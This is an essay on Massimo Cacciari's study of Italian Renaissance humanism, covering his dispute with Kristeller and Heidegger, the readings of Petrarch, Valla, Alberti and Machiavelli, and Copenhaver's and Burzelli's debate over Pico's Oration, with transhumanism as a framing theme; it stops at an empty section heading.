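# Massimo Cacciari's La mente inquieta: Renaissance humanism, human dignity and technology

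## The book and the dispute over whether humanism was philosophy

Massimo Cacciari, born in Venice in 1944, is an Italian philosopher who taught aesthetics at the city's architecture institute, founded a philosophy department in Milan and twice served as mayor of Venice. Much of his work concerns "negative thought", a strand of philosophy for which he draws on Friedrich Nietzsche, Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Einaudi published his short study *La mente inquieta. Saggio sull'Umanesimo* ("The Restless Mind: An Essay on Humanism") in 2019. Its subject is Umanesimo, the Italian movement of the 14th to early 16th centuries whose members renewed thought, language and the arts by studying antiquity. Cacciari claims that the humanists were philosophers in the full sense and saw the human being as restless.

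Cacciari's book about the 15th century comes up in arguments about machines because two later movements define themselves by their relation to humanism. Transhumanism is the hope of overcoming human limits, including ageing and death, by technical enhancement, and some transhumanists claim the humanist Giovanni Pico della Mirandola as a forerunner. Posthumanism is a family of views that deny that humans are central or self-sufficient among animals and machines, though some writers also use the word for whatever would come after transhumanist enhancement. Lollini (2008), in *Humanisms, Posthumanisms, and Neohumanisms*, describes posthumanist writing as an attempt to abandon anthropocentrism, the belief that everything else exists for or around human beings. Anyone who wants to leave humanism behind needs to know what it was, and Cacciari thinks most modern philosophers are wrong about that.

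Cacciari has also spoken directly about technology in a lecture, *Lezione sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), but he mentions neither the book nor the humanists there. Ezio Gamba (2025), who has examined the book closely, describes its explicit aim as historical. Its reviewers report no discussion of artificial intelligence in it, so readers have to infer any bearing it has on machines.

### From introduction to book

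Cacciari first published the text of *La mente inquieta* in 2016 as "Ripensare l'umanesimo" ("Rethinking Humanism"), the long introductory essay to *Umanisti italiani. Pensiero e destino*, an anthology of humanist writings that Raphael Ebgi edited for Einaudi. Three years later Einaudi issued the essay as a separate book of 128 pages, with five chapters and an appendix of sixteen captioned plates. Gisondi (2018), in *M. Cacciari, La mente inquieta. Saggio sull'Umanesimo*, explains the plates by Cacciari's view that humanist ideas were always also images, in paint or in poetry.

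Accounts differ slightly on how much the text changed in between. Carrera (2019), in *The Restless Mind of Italian Humanism*, mentions "some additions", while Gamba found minimal changes, mostly in the footnotes. The opening pages support Gamba. Cacciari's *Ripensare l'umanesimo* begins with almost exactly the same sentences as the book. The most visible revision is to the heading, where "Humanismus e Umanesimo" ("and") became "Humanismus o Umanesimo?" ("or"). This small edit makes the heading a better statement of the first chapter's argument.

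The first chapter deals with earlier interpreters. The later ones take up language, the bond between philology and philosophy, a tragic view of human dignity, and Pico's quarrel over Platonism with Marsilio Ficino, Plato's translator. Roveratto (2020), in *Massimo Cacciari, La mente inquieta. Saggio sull'Umanesimo*, admired the book but thought it largely a compilation, with so many quotations that it was not always clear. The first chapter is indeed dense with names and notes, but it also has a definite thesis about who damaged the humanists' reputation and how.

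### The humanists' modern readers

When Cacciari wrote *La mente inquieta*, historians trained by Eugenio Garin and Cesare Vasoli, two Italian scholars of the Renaissance, had spent decades tracing what the humanists thought, but philosophers were still wary of humanism. Cacciari partly blames the great historians of philosophy, who nearly always treated the movement as a stage on the way to their own positions. He calls this a teleological reading, one that judges a period by what it supposedly led to.

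Giovanni Gentile, the Italian idealist, read the humanists as forerunners of his own doctrine that nothing exists outside the activity of mind. Ernst Cassirer, a German philosopher in the tradition of Kant, measured them against Nicholas of Cusa, the 15th-century cardinal whose mathematical symbolism he thought anticipated the exact sciences, and found that they compared badly. He considered Pico's mathematics still "magical" and his thought so disjointed that he wondered whether Pico belonged in the history of philosophy at all. He judged Ficino more harshly, because Ficino felt the conflict between faith and science but had no theoretical means of resolving it.

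Historians of culture, who had no system to defend, also saw little philosophy in humanism. Paul Oskar Kristeller, a leading 20th-century authority on the Renaissance, wrote that most humanist works have "nothing to do with philosophy even in the vaguest possible sense". Ernst Robert Curtius traced the movement to the teaching of grammar, rhetoric, history and poetry, with philosophy playing almost no part. Cacciari sees in both the influence of Jacob Burckhardt, the 19th-century historian from whom later readers learned to treat the whole period as a rebirth of art.

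Cacciari first replies by asking whether such art could have arisen without an implicit philosophy of art, and whether anyone can think of human beings as makers without some theory of what a human being is. These questions are suggestive but prove little, because historians have to reconstruct an implicit philosophy, and Kristeller was talking about what the humanists wrote. Cacciari's argument about rhetoric is stronger. He notes that for Quintilian, the Roman teacher of oratory, speaking well was only half of the orator's task, since he also had to think well and lead people to civil life. From Coluccio Salutati, chancellor of Florence, to the architect and writer Leon Battista Alberti, the humanists translated Aristotle's word for "political" as *vir civilis*, the civil man. They saw rhetoric as political knowledge with a republican leaning, so treating it only as style leaves out its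 content.

Philologists also had a low opinion of the humanists. Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff, the dominant classical scholar of imperial Germany, valued them only for having found and circulated ancient texts. He considered them men of letters, publicists and teachers rather than philologists, with the possible exception of the Latinist and textual critic Lorenzo Valla. Cacciari traces this judgment, and the philosophers' refusal to count the humanists as philosophers, to the same narrow idea of philology. The humanists understood the word by its Greek roots, as love of *logos*, which means both speech and reason. If thought exists only in words, and words have a history, then studying words is already philosophical work.

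### Umanesimo and Humanismus

Cacciari's central move is to separate Renaissance humanism from Humanismus, the German programme for educating people through the Greek classics that ran from the philologist August Böckh in the 19th century to Wilamowitz and his pupils in the early 20th. Its advocates wanted to defend *Kultur* against *Zivilisation*, by which they meant the nervous, individualistic and relativist life of the modern city. They took Greece as their norm and saw teaching it as something like a religious service to the whole community. Wilamowitz declared in 1902 that Plato in Greek, Goethe in German and Paul in religion would make the young immune to the diseases of the present.

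The programme rested on a picture of the complete "classical" human being, meant as a model for the individual and for an organic community. Cacciari dates its end to the years between the First World War and the fall of the Weimar Republic, when the social order it presupposed collapsed and very different nationalist myths took over. Hitler had been chancellor since January when Werner Jaeger, a successor of Wilamowitz, signed off the first edition of *Paideia*, his history of Greek education, in October 1933. Jaeger still hoped to save European civilisation by bringing it back to the Greeks.

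The German philologists had such intellectual and political authority that their idea of humanism became the general one and shaped how people saw the 15th century. When their programme failed, critics who rejected it believed they were rejecting humanism as such. The Italian humanists of the 15th century were therefore also accused of worshipping a finished, harmonious man at the centre of the universe, although by Cacciari's account they had believed nothing of the kind.

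Bosco (2020), in *Manierismo e Umanesimo*, also discusses the French critics of humanism in the 1960s and quotes Michel Foucault, who called humanism the heaviest inheritance from the 19th century. Bosco counts Foucault among those who rejected what was valuable in humanism along with what was not. That may be a little unfair, since the quotation suggests that Foucault was criticizing a 19th-century humanism and had dated it correctly.

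### Heidegger's Letter and Garin's age of crisis

Heidegger is the most important philosopher in this dispute. In 1946, the French philosopher Jean Beaufret asked him how one might give new meaning to the word "humanism" (Gargiulo, 2018). In his reply, the *Letter on Humanism*, published in Bern in 1947, Heidegger doubted that the word was worth keeping.

Heidegger argued that every humanism starts from a ready answer to the question of what man is, usually that man is an animal with reason added. It therefore takes some account of reality for granted and never asks what it means for anything to be. He thought this was the question that mattered, and that human beings are distinctive because they are open to it. He called the human way of existing *Dasein*, or "being-there". Dasein is thrown into a situation it did not choose and always has to determine itself. In a line that Il Domani d'Italia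 (2024) quotes, Heidegger objects that humanism does not set the humanity of man high enough. He insisted that he was not defending the inhuman.

Some months later in the same year, the same press published a very different account, Garin's book on Italian humanism, in German. Ernesto Grassi, an Italian pupil of Heidegger who edited the series in which the *Letter* appeared, had asked Garin for the book. Gisondi calls it almost a reply to Heidegger. Garin's humanists live in an age of crisis. They know that one order is ending and that they have to define another, and they waver between memory and foreboding, or between scepticism and bold plans of reform. Cacciari adopts this description in his introduction and credits Garin. The dates fit it well enough, since the century runs from the burning of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus to that of the Florentine preacher Girolamo Savonarola, with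 the fall of Constantinople in the middle, as Bellusci (2019) notes in *L'Umanesimo secondo Massimo Cacciari*.

Garin's account lets Cacciari answer Heidegger by arguing that the *Letter* criticizes Humanismus and mistakenly extends the criticism to Umanesimo. Bellusci calls Heidegger's short-sightedness astonishing. Pico had described a creature with no fixed place or nature, which comes close to *Dasein*, and when Heidegger called language the house of Being, he did not notice that he was echoing Valla and Angelo Poliziano, another humanist philologist. Bellusci does not say how much of this comparison is Cacciari's and how much is his own, but Carrera describes the same general aim, to clear the humanists of the Heideggerian charge that they were mere scholars with a fixed doctrine of what man is.

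The answer works against Heidegger's complaint that humanists fix an essence of man, since a humanist who denies that man has one is a good counterexample. But Heidegger also complained that humanism belongs to the modern metaphysics of the subject, in which man sets the terms for everything else. He applied this second complaint to Jean-Paul Sartre too, although Sartre also held that human beings have no essence before they choose one. If denying a given essence did not clear Sartre, it cannot by itself clear Pico. The tragic side of Cacciari's humanists, their conviction that man is master of neither the world nor himself, might clear him.

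The history is also open to some doubt. Wilamowitz and Jaeger built their programme on Greece, whereas Heidegger's quarrel was largely with Rome. In an essay collected in Giacomelli and Givone's *Umanesimo, Humanismus, humanisme* (2019), Marco Gigante traces Heidegger's view of humanism as metaphysics to his interpretation of the Roman world. That interpretation could have led Heidegger to misjudge the Italian humanists without any influence from the German classicists. Cacciari may well be right that Heidegger misjudged the 15th century, but he may have identified only part of the reason.

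### What counts as philosophy

Kristeller deserves more consideration than Cacciari gives him in his first chapter. He defined the *studia humanitatis* as a specific group of subjects: grammar, rhetoric, history, poetry and moral philosophy. A humanist taught these subjects or made a living from them as a secretary or chancellor. Philosophy in the Renaissance university was a separate career, chiefly in logic, natural philosophy and metaphysics, and Aristotelians taught it throughout the period. On that definition, his remark is close to a plain description, since most of what humanists wrote was letters, speeches, histories, grammars and commentaries.

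Kristeller also limited his claim to "most" humanist writing. In *Eight Philosophers of the Italian Renaissance* (1964) he gave chapters to Petrarch, Valla, Ficino and Pico, and Cacciari concedes in a footnote that Kristeller softens his judgement when he discusses single authors. Cacciari's own case rests on a few exceptional writers, including several of the same men, so the two claims can both be true.

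Much of the dispute is therefore about what "philosophy" means. Someone who reserves the word for systematic argument about nature, knowledge and being will side with Kristeller, while someone who also includes reflection on language, history and civic life will side with Garin and Cacciari. Lollini observes that "humanism" has no fixed meaning either, and that any definition of it remains tied to the interpreter's preferences. Even after choosing definitions, we would still have to read Valla and Alberti to find out whether either had a worked-out view of human life that a philosopher today would need to argue with.

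Bosco suggests that Cacciari may commit the same error he finds in Gentile and Cassirer, reading the humanists in the light of his own position. The suggestion has some merit, since Cacciari calls the human being *esserci*, the standard Italian rendering of *Dasein*, and his Pico does sound like a reader of *Being and Time*. Bosco still finds Cacciari's humanism more plausible than anything advocates of the "posthuman" have offered. Sergio Givone, in the collection he edited with Giacomelli, also accepts Cacciari's case and rejects the equation of humanism with anthropocentrism. Givone has professional ties to Cacciari, however, as the masthead of Paradosso (2019), the journal that published the collection, lists both men on its directing board.

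Lollini names Michele Ciliberto, a historian of Renaissance philosophy, among the scholars who, like Cacciari, find the usual picture of the Renaissance too harmonious and coherent. In *Il nuovo Umanesimo* (2017), Ciliberto also makes an ethical and political proposal for the present. Gamba contrasts this with *La mente inquieta*, in which Cacciari states no such proposal. A reader who wants guidance from the book has to infer it from what Cacciari says about Petrarch, Alberti, Machiavelli and Pico.

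## The restless mind from Petrarch to Machiavelli

In his second and third chapters, Cacciari develops the premise behind his defence of philology, that thought exists only in words. Bellusci reverses Descartes to express it as *dico ergo cogito* ("I speak, therefore I think"). On this view, *ratio* (reasoning) and *oratio* (speech) belong together.

Gisondi explains that for Cacciari's humanists a language is also a living thing, which a community shares and which expresses a whole age. Anyone who inherits a philosophical term also inherits the assumptions of the people who coined it, and may mistake them for features of the world. For Roveratto, this is why philology came first in the humanists' *renovatio*, their renewal of the present through a return to ancient models. To revive an ancient idea, they had to work out what its words had meant to the ancients before deciding what to do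 with them in the present, and copying ancient style was not enough for that.

In a passage that Bellusci quotes from page 39, Cacciari imagines Hermes, the messenger god, going back and forth between Philology and Philosophy. Philology would be blind without philosophy to direct it, and philosophy would be an empty school exercise if the arts and the particular sciences did not keep feeding it. For example, someone who knows every use of the word "good" in Plato still has to ask whether Plato was right. Carrera states Cacciari's thesis more strongly, saying that philology "is" philosophy, from Valla to Nietzsche. The Hermes passage supports a weaker claim, because a messenger between philology and philosophy implies that they are distinct.

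### Dante's vernacular and Valla's Latin

Cacciari finds the background to all this in Dante's *De vulgari eloquentia*, an unfinished Latin treatise of about 1304 on poetry in the vernacular. Dante goes through fourteen Italian dialects in search of an "illustrious" vernacular, fit for serious poetry and for a court. He finds traces of it everywhere, but no single town speaks it. He says the dialects differ because people rebuilt their languages as they pleased after Babel, and because man is a most unstable and variable animal, so no language could stay as it was. Dante thus already uses restlessness, the theme of Cacciari's fourth chapter, to explain why languages change.

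Valla's *Elegantiae*, a long study of Latin usage, distinguishes near-synonyms by looking at how ancient authors used them. In his *Dialectical Disputations* he applied the same method to the language of university philosophers. He argued that their term *ens*, "being", is a participle that means only "a thing that is", so the ordinary word *res*, "thing", can replace it. He also thought that coinages such as "entity" and "quiddity" were bad Latin and led people to imagine objects that did not exist.

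An Aristotelian could reply that Latin grammar does not settle what exists, and that a science may need words Cicero lacked. That seems to me a good reply, but it is a philosophical one, and Cacciari's argument requires only that Valla said something a philosopher has to answer.

In his most famous work, Valla applied the history of words outside philosophy. For centuries popes and their lawyers had appealed to the Donation of Constantine, a document in which the emperor, cured of leprosy by Pope Sylvester, hands over Rome, Italy and the western provinces to him and his successors. In 1440 Valla argued that it was a forgery, which removed a legal basis for papal rule over the West. He reasoned that if a text uses words in ways that arose only later, its supposed author did not write it. The Constantine of the document consults his "satraps", a title for Persian governors that had no place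 in a Roman decree of the fourth century. He also gives the pope a "diadem" of gold and jewels, though in Constantine's day the word meant a band of cloth.

Besides examining vocabulary, Valla asked why an emperor would give away half his empire and why nobody had recorded Sylvester taking possession of it. He was not neutral, since he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting the pope over Naples.

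The example of the Donation does not seem to be Cacciari's. In his opening pages he mentions Valla only as the one humanist Wilamowitz might have accepted as a philologist, and no reviewer reports a discussion of the Donation. The example also supports Cacciari's thesis less than it first appears to, because Wilamowitz could have admired Valla's exposure of the forgery without calling it philosophy. That would have been harder with the argument about *ens*.

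### A restlessness with a cure

Bellusci connects the chapters on language with the one on human nature through the idea that every *cogitatio*, or act of thinking, is also an agitation. The etymology supports this, because *cogitare* comes from *co-agitare*, "to shake together". On this account, nature keeps everything in motion, and the mind most of all.

Cacciari takes his title phrase from Lucretius, the Roman poet of the first century BC who put the physics of Epicurus into verse. Lucretius held that the mind consists of tiny, round, very mobile atoms, because nothing moves as fast as thought. He also described a rich man who leaves his town house out of boredom, drives his ponies to the country as if the villa were on fire, yawns on the threshold and hurries back to town. The man is trying to get away from himself. Lucretius thought he could be cured if he understood the cause of his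 illness, because he would then drop everything else, study the nature of things and stop fearing death.

Petrarch, the 14th-century poet with whom accounts of humanism usually begin, knew of a different cure for restlessness, which was to rest in God. Augustine had opened his *Confessions* by telling God that "our heart is restless until it rests in you", and Petrarch made Augustine his interlocutor in the *Secretum*. William Draper translated this dialogue as *Petrarch's Secret* (1911), though Petrarch's own longer title was "The Secret Conflict of My Cares". The London Magazine's *The Fig and the Laurel* connects the work with Petrarch's letter about climbing Mont Ventoux, which already shows a man at odds with himself.

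Augustine questions a character called Franciscus for three days while Truth looks on in silence. Augustine maintains that anyone who fully wills to escape misery will do so. Franciscus protests that he has willed it and wept over it without result, and Augustine answers that he has never willed it wholeheartedly. On the third day Augustine names the two chains that hold Franciscus, his love for Laura and his love of fame. Franciscus accepts the diagnosis and promises to gather the scattered fragments of his soul, but he has other work to finish first. Augustine tells him that he is calling his lack of will a lack of power. The dialogue ends with Franciscus praying that the waves in his mind will subside.

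Petrarch therefore knows where to find rest, though he keeps putting off seeking it. Bellusci mentions that Petrarch disliked any ethics in which knowing the good is enough for doing it, and the *Secretum* shows why. Franciscus loses nearly every argument in the dialogue but hardly changes. He lacks conversion, which for a Christian depends on grace, and Cacciari's Petrarch can still hope for that.

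### Alberti's restless animal

In the next century that hope becomes much fainter in the work of Leon Battista Alberti. Cacciari sees a dark side to him, as do Loredana Chines and Andrea Severi in their edition of his *Autobiografia e altre opere latine* (2012). They find a dark restlessness in the Latin works that contrasts with the "universal man" usually ranked with Leonardo.

Alberti's Italian dialogue *Theogenius*, from about 1440, has one of the clearest statements of the theme. In the second book, a speaker says that nature has ordered all mortal things to be in constant motion. Bodies are either growing or declining, with only a very short time in between. The earth carries flowers, then fruit, then snow, and people's moods change just as quickly, from glad to sad to angry to suspicious.

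The speaker says that other animals are content with what suits them, while man always looks for something new and so makes trouble for himself. The land was not enough for him, so he ploughed the sea. He rummaged under water and inside mountains and tried to get above the clouds, and someone in Athens is supposed to have made a wooden dove fly. The speaker exclaims, "O restless animal, most impatient of any state and condition of his own". He suspects that nature sometimes tires of our wanting to know all her secrets and to correct and counterfeit her, and that she invents new disasters for her own amusement.

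No reviewer says that Cacciari uses this dialogue, although its wording is close to what Gamba reports from page 57 of the book. It contains most of what Cacciari needs for his argument, because in it ships, mines and flying machines come from the same discontent that makes people a danger to themselves.

The first book of *Theogenius* is harder to fit into this account. In it, the old man Genipatro tells the spoiled young Tichipedo that he has lost his family and much else, has learned from the philosophers how to bear it, and now neither fears fortune nor wants anything from it. The dialogue presents this Stoic calm as an example to follow. But when Tichipedo is close to tears, Genipatro admits that he had been talking more to console himself than to prove himself the better man, so Alberti leaves open how calm he really is.

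Alberti's *Momus*, a Latin satire written in the 1440s, is less comforting. Momus, the god of fault-finding, is thrown out of heaven and causes havoc on earth, where he tries various ways of life and decides that the tramp's is the best. Jupiter, tired of human complaints, plans to build a better world but cannot think how, and his gods learn nothing from consulting the philosophers. Late in the book Charon, the ferryman of the dead, tells a story in which men wear mud masks so well made that only a close look through the eyeholes reveals them. The masks dissolve when their wearers cross the river into the underworld. Petrarch's Franciscus could appeal to someone wiser than himself, but Alberti's gods are as vain and indecisive as the people who pray to them.

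Bosco makes the mask central to his reading of Cacciari, whose human being is a "simulator and dissimulator" with no true face underneath. He calls this mannerism, a word Cacciari never uses. Charon's story does not quite support Bosco, since its masks do cover real faces, though people see those faces only after death.

### Valla's pleasure and Machiavelli's runner

Valla had a much more cheerful view of life. In his dialogue *On Pleasure* (1431), a Stoic complains that nature has treated human beings badly, and an Epicurean answers that nature is generous and that pleasure is the good. A Christian speaker then corrects them both by placing the highest pleasure in heaven. Bellusci traces Valla's "optimism" to Epicurus and Lucretius and contrasts it with the tragic humanism of Alberti and Machiavelli. Cacciari's title also comes from Lucretius, though Valla is the humanist it fits least well.

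Early in his unfinished poem *L'asino* (electronic edition, 1997), known in English as *The Golden Ass*, Machiavelli tells of a young Florentine who could not stop running through the streets. After his father had tried every doctor, a quack bled the young man, held a hundred perfumes to his nose and pronounced him cured, provided that someone went out with him for four months. He walked about sensibly for over a month. Then he came to the corner of the Via Larga and saw the street straight and wide in front of him. He dropped his cloak, said that Christ himself would not hold him there, and started running again, as he did for the rest of his life. Machiavelli draws the moral that our mind always follows its natural bent and leaves us no defence against habit or nature.

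In the third chapter, a servant of the enchantress Circe tells the narrator that the planets wander without rest and nothing on earth stays the same, and that this brings both peace and war. She tells him to face the blows of fortune without tears. Gisondi finds the same attitude in *Momus* and in this poem. Human beings are at fortune's mercy, but they can see some of its blows coming, and their laws, languages and republics can outlive them. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli compares fortune to a river that floods the plain, but people can build banks against it while the weather is good. *Virtù*, his word for the energy and skill of people who act well in dangerous times, consists largely in building those banks early enough.

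### One source for making and harming

Cacciari draws the central claim of his fourth chapter from these authors. As Bellusci reports it, a human being who miraculously found peace and satisfaction would no longer be a wound to other people, but he would also no longer be inventive, productive or "civil", capable of building a common life. This humanism is tragic because the same dissatisfaction produces both what people create and the harm they do, so nobody can remove one and keep the other. Cacciari adds on page 59 that we are destined to be restless and insatiable, but that we decide what form to give this restlessness.

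Cacciari does not mean this as despair. In a passage that Bosco quotes, he links Alberti to Giacomo Leopardi, the 19th-century poet whose last great poem is about the broom that flowers on the slopes of Vesuvius. Cacciari suggests that readers who think they have reached the bottom of the two writers' pessimism may find the flower if they keep digging. He does not expect a "new man", only opposed possibilities that grow from the same source.

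Destiny and decision are compatible if restlessness is like Machiavelli's river, which people can direct but not stop. Machiavelli gives a political example in the *Discourses*, where he argues that the quarrels between nobles and plebeians, which others blamed for Rome's troubles, kept it free because it had institutions for fighting them out. The runner in the Via Larga is a problem for this view because he has no say in what form his restlessness takes. If the moral of his story holds for everyone, Cacciari's second sentence is too hopeful.

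The claim about invention is also less secure than it sounds. In another of Alberti's dialogues, on peace of mind, one speaker says that when worries keep him awake, he calms himself by mentally designing unheard-of machines for moving enormous weights. This partly supports Cacciari, since agitation starts the work. But the work brings some peace, and the speaker does not seem to become less inventive as he calms down. Cacciari can answer that he means complete and lasting rest, which no one has ever had, but then its effect on us is untested.

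### How far the humanists agreed

Bellusci calls the group of thinkers Cacciari brings together "composite and polyphonic", and they differ greatly. Petrarch believes that rest is possible, though he has not reached it. Valla thinks nature is kind. Only Alberti and Machiavelli come close to holding that restlessness has no cure, and Alberti does so more in some works than in others. Bellusci also sees a tension between Machiavelli and the Platonism of Ficino and Pico.

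Alberti and Machiavelli, the two darkest authors, agree partly because they draw on a shared source. Alberti's speaker says that man is born naked and weeping and does not laugh for forty days, which comes straight from the Roman encyclopaedist Pliny. Machiavelli ends his poem with a pig who uses much the same material to explain why it would rather not become human again. Roveratto notes that the unfinished human being was already a classical theme. Writers who repeat a commonplace may well believe it, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a common philosophy than if they had reached the idea independently.

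A different choice of texts would give a more optimistic picture. Giannozzo Manetti, for example, is hard to read as a tragic thinker. He wrote *On the Dignity and Excellence of Man* in the early 1450s partly to refute a famous medieval treatise on human misery, and filled it with praise of the human body and of human works, including Brunelleschi's dome in Florence. Gisondi names him among the writers whose theme of dignity fed the stereotype of man at the centre of the cosmos.

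*Renaissance Humanism and Its Discontents*, a paper written for a 2011 workshop in Tel Aviv, traces the creative energy of humanist culture to its tensions, including one between rational certainty and a sense of mutability. On this account, the restlessness belongs to the whole movement, which includes Manetti's confidence as much as Alberti's gloom. Carrera describes Cacciari's humanists similarly, as trying to reconcile the classics with Christianity and bring peace to their cities, and repeatedly failing. Petrarch, Valla, Alberti and Machiavelli could all have recognised that problem, though they would not have agreed that it had no solution.

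## Pico's unfinished human being and the transhumanist claim to it

Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, a nobleman from near Modena, did think the problem had a solution, and at 23 he planned to present it in Rome. Late in 1486 he printed 900 short theses, many under the names of Christian, Muslim, Jewish and pagan authorities, and challenged anyone to debate them in public early the next year. He also wrote an opening speech, but Pope Innocent VIII stopped the debate and Pico never gave it. Brian Copenhaver, a historian of philosophy and magic, explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giovanni Pico della Mirandola* (2008) that Pico left the speech unpublished and untitled. Later editors gave it its famous name.

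### No archetype left

In his *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, Pico della Mirandola first asks why people consider man the greatest wonder in the world. The usual answers are that man stands midway between the higher and lower creatures, rules the beasts and interprets nature. Pico finds these answers unsatisfying because, by the same reasoning, we ought to admire the angels more.

Pico's own answer is a story about the creation. God has finished the world and filled every level of it, and now wants someone to think about its plan and love its beauty. But he has no archetype, or pattern, left for a new creature, no inheritance to give it, and no empty seat for it. He therefore decides that this creature, with nothing of its own, will share in whatever belongs to each of the others.

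God sets Adam in the middle of the world and tells him that he has no fixed home, form or function. Laws confine the nature of all other beings, but Adam, "constrained by no limits", will decide the limits of his own nature. He can sink to the level of the beasts or be reborn among the divine.

Pico adds that every human being starts with the seeds of all kinds of life and grows into whichever he cultivates. He may live like a plant, a beast, a heavenly being or an angel, and if no created life satisfies him, his spirit may become one with God. Pico calls him a chameleon. Pico means moral and intellectual changes, however. He defines a plant by its lack of sensation rather than its bark, so a man who lives for his appetites is a plant, whatever he looks like.

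### Homeless by nature

Cacciari's answer to Heidegger depends heavily on this story, because a creature made without an archetype has no essence for a humanist to define. Bellusci describes this condition with the Greek word *aoikos*, "homeless". In Cacciari's reading of Pico, the human miracle is this homelessness, which makes a bestial, human or divine life equally possible.

This indeterminacy is also a danger, because Pico's Adam, unlike a lion, can fail to become anything worth being. He might also tend every seed a little and let none ripen, which is close to what Petrarch's Franciscus feared when he spoke of the scattered fragments of his soul. Roveratto finds the tragic element of Cacciari's reading in the fact that the same indeterminacy allows both the rise towards God and the fall into the passions. Pico himself warned his audience not to turn God's gift of free choice into something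 harmful.

On this reading, dignity is a task, and nobody has it simply by being human. That fits most of the speech, but Pico also says, before Adam has chosen anything, that man has a rank even the stars might envy. So the freedom to choose is already an honour, though a person can disgrace it.

Cacciari claims, second, that nobody completes the ascent. According to Bellusci, he holds that human beings never become wholly angelic or divine and never resist brutishness once and for all. Freedom therefore offers no way out of the condition that Alberti and Machiavelli described more pessimistically. Some passages in the *Oration* support this. Pico recalls Jacob's dream of a ladder on which angels climb up and down, and he recommends contemplation partly because it prepares people to come back down to the duties of active life. The end of the speech is much harder to reconcile with Cacciari's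 claim.

### Ficino's chain and Pico's theses

The last part of Cacciari's book, which he calls "the impossible peace", is about Pico's attempt to reconcile philosophies and religions. Cacciari contrasts this attempt with the work of Marsilio Ficino, Pico's older friend. Ficino traced Plato's philosophy back to Zoroaster and to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary Egyptian sage, and thought that this ancient wisdom agreed with Christianity. The "golden chain" therefore runs in one line from the first sages through Plato to the Church. Roveratto adds that Ficino chose sources, nearly all Neoplatonic, that would fit Christian revelation.

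Pico wanted to include more thinkers and traditions. In the first part of his *Conclusions* he arranged 402 theses under 28 headings, from the theologian Albert the Great through Averroes, Avicenna and Maimonides to the Jewish mystics of the Kabbalah. The other 498 theses were his own. In these he asserted that Plato and Aristotle agree in meaning on every question and differ only in words, and that Aquinas and his critic Duns Scotus could also be reconciled.

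Ficino and Pico also disagreed on particular doctrines. Ficino thought every philosopher had to know something of the stars, because he believed they reveal the sympathy connecting all things. According to Roveratto, Pico valued the stars only as objects of mathematics. Ficino also followed the Platonists in placing the One, the source of everything, above being itself. Pico denied in an unfinished treatise that the One is higher than being, and Ficino objected politely.

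Bellusci calls Pico's project *concordia discors*, a harmony made of disagreements. Gisondi explains the reasoning behind it: if reality is plural and full of contraries, no single school can grasp all of it, so thinkers need several complementary points of view. They should look for unity among these without forcing them into one form. The peace is impossible because the work never ends, but Bellusci thinks the attempt shows what dialogue between cultures can do.

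That is a generous description of the *Conclusions*. Copenhaver argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Pico aimed to win debates. Pico often altered the doctrines he attributed to others, and after proclaiming concord in the second part he moved straight to a section on dissent. His main translator of Kabbalah, a converted Jew known as Flavius Mithridates, had slipped Christian phrases into the texts, and Pico claimed that magic and Kabbalah proved the divinity of Christ. A Jewish reader of the time would probably not have felt that Pico had left his tradition intact.

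Pico is also a difficult case for Cacciari's thesis that philology is a form of philosophy. At 22 he wrote a letter to the Venetian scholar Ermolao Barbaro defending the university philosophers' technical Latin, the kind of language Valla had attacked, and Copenhaver considers the *Conclusions* thoroughly medieval in content and presentation. The best evidence for the thesis is the unfinished attack on astrology that Pico wrote at the end of his life. In it he used historical scholarship to question how ancient the astrologers' authorities were, treating Zoroaster as a man who had lived at a particular time.

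### Copenhaver's challenge

Copenhaver maintains that the *Oration* is not about human dignity at all. He blames Wilhelm Tennemann, a follower of Kant who wrote a history of philosophy around 1800, for being the first to read God's speech to Adam as a statement of a morality founded on freedom. Burckhardt made this reading part of the general picture of the Renaissance in 1860. Cassirer passed it on to the 20th century, as did Garin, whom Cacciari acknowledges as his guide.

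In Copenhaver's view, these readers stopped too early. God tells Adam that he can be what he likes, but Pico then tells his audience what they ought to be, and it is not human. They should become angels, which have no bodies, no sex and finally no separate selves. Copenhaver reconstructs a course of seven stages:

1. moral philosophy, which calms the passions
2. dialectic, or logic, which clears up confusions of reason
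3. natural philosophy
4. theology
5. magic, which carries the soul through the heavens
6. Kabbalah, which turns embodied people into pure spirits
7. union with God

Pico's last sentences on the subject are consistent with this. He writes that those of us who reach the summit "shall no longer be ourselves" but will become the God who made us.

Luca Burzelli, a historian at Leuven, replied to the book in which Copenhaver set out this argument at length. Burzelli's *Specters of Pico* (2022) shows that several 16th-century Italians had already read the speech as praise of human nature. Pietro Pomponazzi, an Aristotelian professor, paraphrased God's words to Adam in a lecture course of 1522, although he disapproved of Pico's view. In Giovan Battista Gelli's dialogue *Circe* (1549), Ulysses talks with companions the enchantress Circe has turned into animals. When an elephant asks him what dignity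 free will gives to man, Ulysses answers that the sages of Egypt called man the great miracle because of his free will alone. Alessandro Farra practically translated the *Oration* in a 1564 discourse on the divinity of man, and the printer put "dignity" instead of "divinity" in the heading on some pages.

Burzelli therefore refutes the claim that the theme of dignity is a modern invention. But he concedes that none of these readers understood dignity as self-sufficiency. For Farra and the Franciscan Francesco Zorzi, it was the human ability to come close to God. This concession leaves much of Copenhaver's argument unrefuted, including the part that most affects Cacciari.

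Pico's text supports Cacciari's view of the human being as indeterminate and in danger, and Copenhaver accepts that Pico starts from the human power to change. Carrera says that Cacciari plays down the reading that puts man at the centre, so he is not defending a Kantian Pico either. His idea that the ascent never ends is harder to defend. In a passage that Copenhaver translates, Pico promises that we will fully enjoy "the holiest peace", in which all our spirits become absolutely one. This contradicts Cacciari twice, because Pico expects to reach peace and because he describes a unity in which the many parts disappear. In this respect Pico is closer to Petrarch, who believed in a rest he had not found, than to Alberti.

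Cacciari could point to what happened to Pico's plan. A papal commission condemned seven of the theses and declared six suspect, and when Pico defended them, the pope denounced all 900. Pico fled to France, where he was briefly imprisoned. He died at 31, on the day French troops took Florence. But the failure of one plan does not show that peace is impossible, and Pico might have blamed his enemies in Rome. Bellusci offers a better defence when he says that Cacciari uses becoming God as an impossible extreme, which measures what people can do and spurs them on. That is a reasonable view of ideals, but Pico thought that people could reach this one.

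### Bostrom's ancestor

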